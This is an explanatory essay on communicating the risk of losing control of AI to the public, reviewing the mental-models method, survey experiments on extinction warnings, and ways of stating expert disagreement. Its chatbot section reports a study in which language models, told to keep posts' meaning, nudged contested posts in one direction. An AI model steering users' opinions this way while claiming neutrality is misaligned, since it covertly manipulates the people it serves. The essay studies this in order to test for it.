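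Suppose a country is holding a referendum on a law requiring independent tests before companies release powerful AI models. Its electoral commission has to send every household a leaflet about the risk of losing control of AI. The steps below follow *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, but the interview findings about AI are invented.

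1. Map what experts know. The commission asks some voters what they are trying to decide, and then asks experts what bears on that decision. It draws the answers as an influence diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change a prediction of the second. Here, arrows might run from a model's abilities, and from the goals it picked up in training, to whether tests would reveal a problem. More arrows would lead to whether the company delays the release, whether people could still shut the model down, and how much harm it does.

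2. Interview the audience. The interviewer starts with an open request, such as "Tell me what you think about AI getting out of control", and then follows up on whatever people mention. In a study of radon in homes, such interviews revealed that people thought the gas contaminated a house for good, like toxic waste, when the problem is easy to fix. A questionnaire can then show how common each belief is. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* used a simpler version of this step. It asked people why they agreed or disagreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and sorted the objections into themes.

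3. Find the gaps that matter. Some interviewees might think that engineers write a model's rules line by line and could simply delete a dangerous one. Others might think that a model is safe once it passes a test. The experts' map can have gaps too. In Kenya, food safety experts didn't know that shoppers were refusing disinfected poultry because they feared the disinfectant. Voters might likewise ask who pays the testers, which the experts had left out. The commission should keep only what could change a vote. Fischhoff describes a study of this kind on an operation to clear a neck artery, in which only a few of the many possible side effects made any practical difference to a patient's choice.

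4. Draft the message. The leaflet would explain how a model acquires its behaviour, what a test can and can't reveal, and who would pay for it. It would leave out whether AI could be conscious, unless the interviews showed that this affects how people would vote.

5. Test and revise. People from the audience read the draft and say whatever comes into their heads. If they read "the model passed its safety tests" and say "so it's harmless", the sentence has failed. The next draft could say, "The tests found no sign that the model resists being shut down, but it might behave differently outside the tests." The commission repeats this until readers stop misunderstanding the text.

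The evidence for this procedure is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in 2014, found over 100 papers that applied the method, but only 12 that tested the resulting message against another. All 12 reported some benefit, usually an increase in readers' knowledge. However, only five assigned readers at random, only four tested the message on the people it was meant for, and at least one of the method's inventors took part in each of the seven American studies.

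The method also assumes that the experts' model is more accurate than the public's, which is less certain for AI. Toxicologists and engineers studying a typical hazard can usually agree on one diagram, but AI experts disagree about central parts of theirs, such as whether people could always switch off a dangerous system. The commission should mark those arrows as disputed and say so in the leaflet. If it uses only one group's diagram, it will correct voters for beliefs that other experts share.

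### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and faked videos. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which saw no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

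The table shows how far the catastrophic headlines moved the ratings, compared with the control group:

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

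After correction for the many tests, only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 are statistically significant. The one result that suggests distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in the third experiment, whose results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. That wording fits the evidence better than the unqualified "do not distract" in the paper's title.

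A rating scale is also a weak test of whether one risk distracts people from another, because people can raise one rating without lowering the other. Parliamentary time and research budgets are limited, so giving more to one risk leaves less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

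In the third experiment, participants thought catastrophic outcomes were less likely than present harms but would have about as much impact if they happened. A warning that focuses on how terrible extinction would be therefore doesn't address their main doubt, which is about how likely it is.

Longer texts about AI's dangers can reduce readers' faith in safety testing, which should concern anyone who wants public support for testing laws. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterward, participants had less faith in safety testing and a worse view of AI's effect on society. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. Another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI systems in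 either human or plain technical terms, and the difference in wording had little or no effect.

Even experts don't necessarily change their minds after reading about AI safety. Field gave AI experts short texts on the subject, which they mostly liked, but any rise in their concern was too small to distinguish from chance.

### An evening at Harvard

The largest shift in these studies came from a live event and is also the hardest to interpret. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and the moderator wrote, reports the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys before and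 after the event.

Most of the 89 people (54) gave the same estimate of existential risk as before, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered it. The median rose from 50% to 70% only because it crossed from one answer band into the next; the mean rose by about 6 points. Of the 15 newcomers, who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

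The audience was self-selected and there was no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also give the answers they think he wants, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the true shift was smaller than measured.

The newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The survey didn't test whether they understood the arguments better, including the ones against Soares, so the talk may have persuaded them without informing them. Organisers of a similar event could randomly assign registrants to this talk or one on another subject, then ask both groups a month later what they know and what they believe.

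### Stating expert disagreement honestly

Communicators sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. The effect on trust depends on how they express it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed 1,122 people an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Adding a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) lowered trust in the number by 0.21 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Saying only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" lowered trust by one point, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found that a range may slightly reduce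 trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source.

Some people react badly to being given a numerical range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research in which between 25% and 49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

These results may not carry over fully to AI. The unemployment range was within 5% of the central figure, and the uncertainty came from measurement. AI researchers' estimates run from 0% to 70% because they disagree about the future. Some studies have found that open conflict between experts does reduce credibility, and Fischhoff describes how people in the climate change debate took disagreement among scientists to mean that one guess was as good as another. But leaving out the disagreement on AI would be misleading, and saying only that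 "experts disagree" is the kind of vague statement that did worst in the experiment.

"Experts put the risk at 5%" hides what the risk is, who the experts were, when they answered and how much they disagreed. An honest version needs more words:

In October 2023, 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question gave no time frame. The median answer was 5%, but at least one researcher in 20 said 0%, and about one in 20 said 70% or more. Most invited researchers did not take part, and nobody knows how good this group is at such forecasts.

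If there is room for only one sentence, it could read: "AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave anything from 0% to 70% or more for the chance that AI will one day cause human extinction or a similar loss of power, with a middle answer of 5%." Editors will want to cut "or a similar loss of power", but the sentence needs it because the survey question covered that outcome as well as extinction.

With more space, the next thing to add is why the estimates vary, such as the dispute over whether people could always switch AI off. Readers can follow that argument and look for evidence on it, which they can't do with a bare percentage.

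### Chatbots as a new channel

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a reader's own question about AI risk at any hour. But it may present a consensus that people don't share. Models' estimates of extinction risk cluster around 10% and vary far less than researchers' estimates. Someone who checks one chatbot's figure against three others will probably get a similar one each time, and could mistake this for confirmation from independent sources.

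People also see AI-written text they didn't ask for. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes (2025)* tested summaries in a simulated search engine and found that their position on the page affected users' attitudes. Summaries that stressed benefits were more persuasive to people who already trusted AI. If the same holds for summaries about AI, one that stresses its benefits will mostly reinforce the views of people who already like AI.

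Models can also change what people say to one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models draft or improve social media posts on contested topics such as gun control and nuclear energy, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. The researchers used text classifiers to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the post-improvement task, Gemma 3 moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way. Clearer wording can't fully explain this, because it would push posts on opposite sides further apart instead of moving both in one direction. The study didn't cover AI risk, so the direction of any shift there is unknown.

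Tsirtsis and colleagues also used a mathematical model to show how small edits could add up in a social network. In the model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the edited opinions they read. As an invented example, suppose everyone starts at 0.50, gives their starting opinion a weight of 20%, and reads posts that an AI system has moved a tenth of the way towards 0.80. The first edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53. People then write new posts from their shifted opinions, the system edits those too, and opinions settle at the value x where x = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08), which is about 0.59. The final shift is about three times the size of the first edit. If people gave their starting opinion a weight of 50%, they would settle at about 0.53, with no amplification. The effect of the edits therefore depends on how much weight people give their starting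 opinions and on how many of their posts go through the same system.

Before a public body relies on a chatbot to explain AI risk, it can run the editing test on that chatbot. It would collect a few hundred posts that call AI dangerous and as many that call the danger overblown, have the chatbot polish them, and ask people to score the original and polished versions without knowing which is which. If the shifts in score have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, 200 posts are enough to detect an average shift of about 0.04. Each side's shifts need a separate average, because if the chatbot softens both sides, the shifts would cancel out in a combined average.

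The body should also ask the chatbot about the risk while posing as a worried parent, a sceptical engineer and someone with no stated view, and check whether each gets the same evidence, with the spread and the date. When the answers lean one way, the developer can remove its instructions to the model one at a time to find the cause. Tsirtsis and colleagues did something similar with the feature on X that explains posts, and traced an anti-abortion lean to a single guideline from the company. In the last test, half the participants would use the chatbot and half would read the leaflet, and everyone would then answer factual questions and say how sure they are. If the chatbot makes people surer but not better informed, it isn't ready. The developer should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

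### Four common failures

Most of these failures show up if a few readers say in their own words what they took from the message.

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | "The model passed all its safety tests." | Readers conclude that nothing can go wrong |
| Alarm without an action | "AI could kill us all." | Readers are more worried but can't name anything that they or the government could do |
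| Comparison with a voluntary risk | "You're more likely to die driving to work." | Readers answer that they chose to drive |
| Unexplained probability | "The risk is 5%." | Readers give different answers about what might happen, and by when |

Silence about a risk can falsely reassure people. Fischhoff notes that companies often say nothing about a risk because they consider it under control, and that their silence looks suspicious once the risk becomes news. A regulator can avoid this by publishing, before an incident, what it has and hasn't tested.

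People may not need to be alarmed to support a policy. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), people backed six measures, including safety tests and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction warnings haven't produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when messages are about harms closer to people's own lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. That may be good advice for a campaign, but a public body that thinks extinction is a serious possibility can't leave it out because another subject gets a better response. It can say what the government is doing about the danger and how people can influence that.

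A 1988 guide for chemical plant managers included a table of familiar risks, but warned them in capital letters that using it for comparisons could severely damage their credibility. Such comparisons tempt experts because they seem to put a number in perspective, but they can leave out differences in benefits and control. Driving, for example, gets people to work, and they can reduce the risk by slowing down or avoid it by taking the train. Comparing two ways of releasing the same AI model is more useful, because the benefits are similar and somebody has to choose between them.

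A message about how AI changes a risk should give the risk before and after, over the same period, so that readers can work out both the relative and the absolute change. Fischhoff gives the example of a technology that raises a risk from one in a million to two in a million. "Doubles the risk" and "adds one death per million people" are both accurate, but they may lead readers to demand very different compensation.
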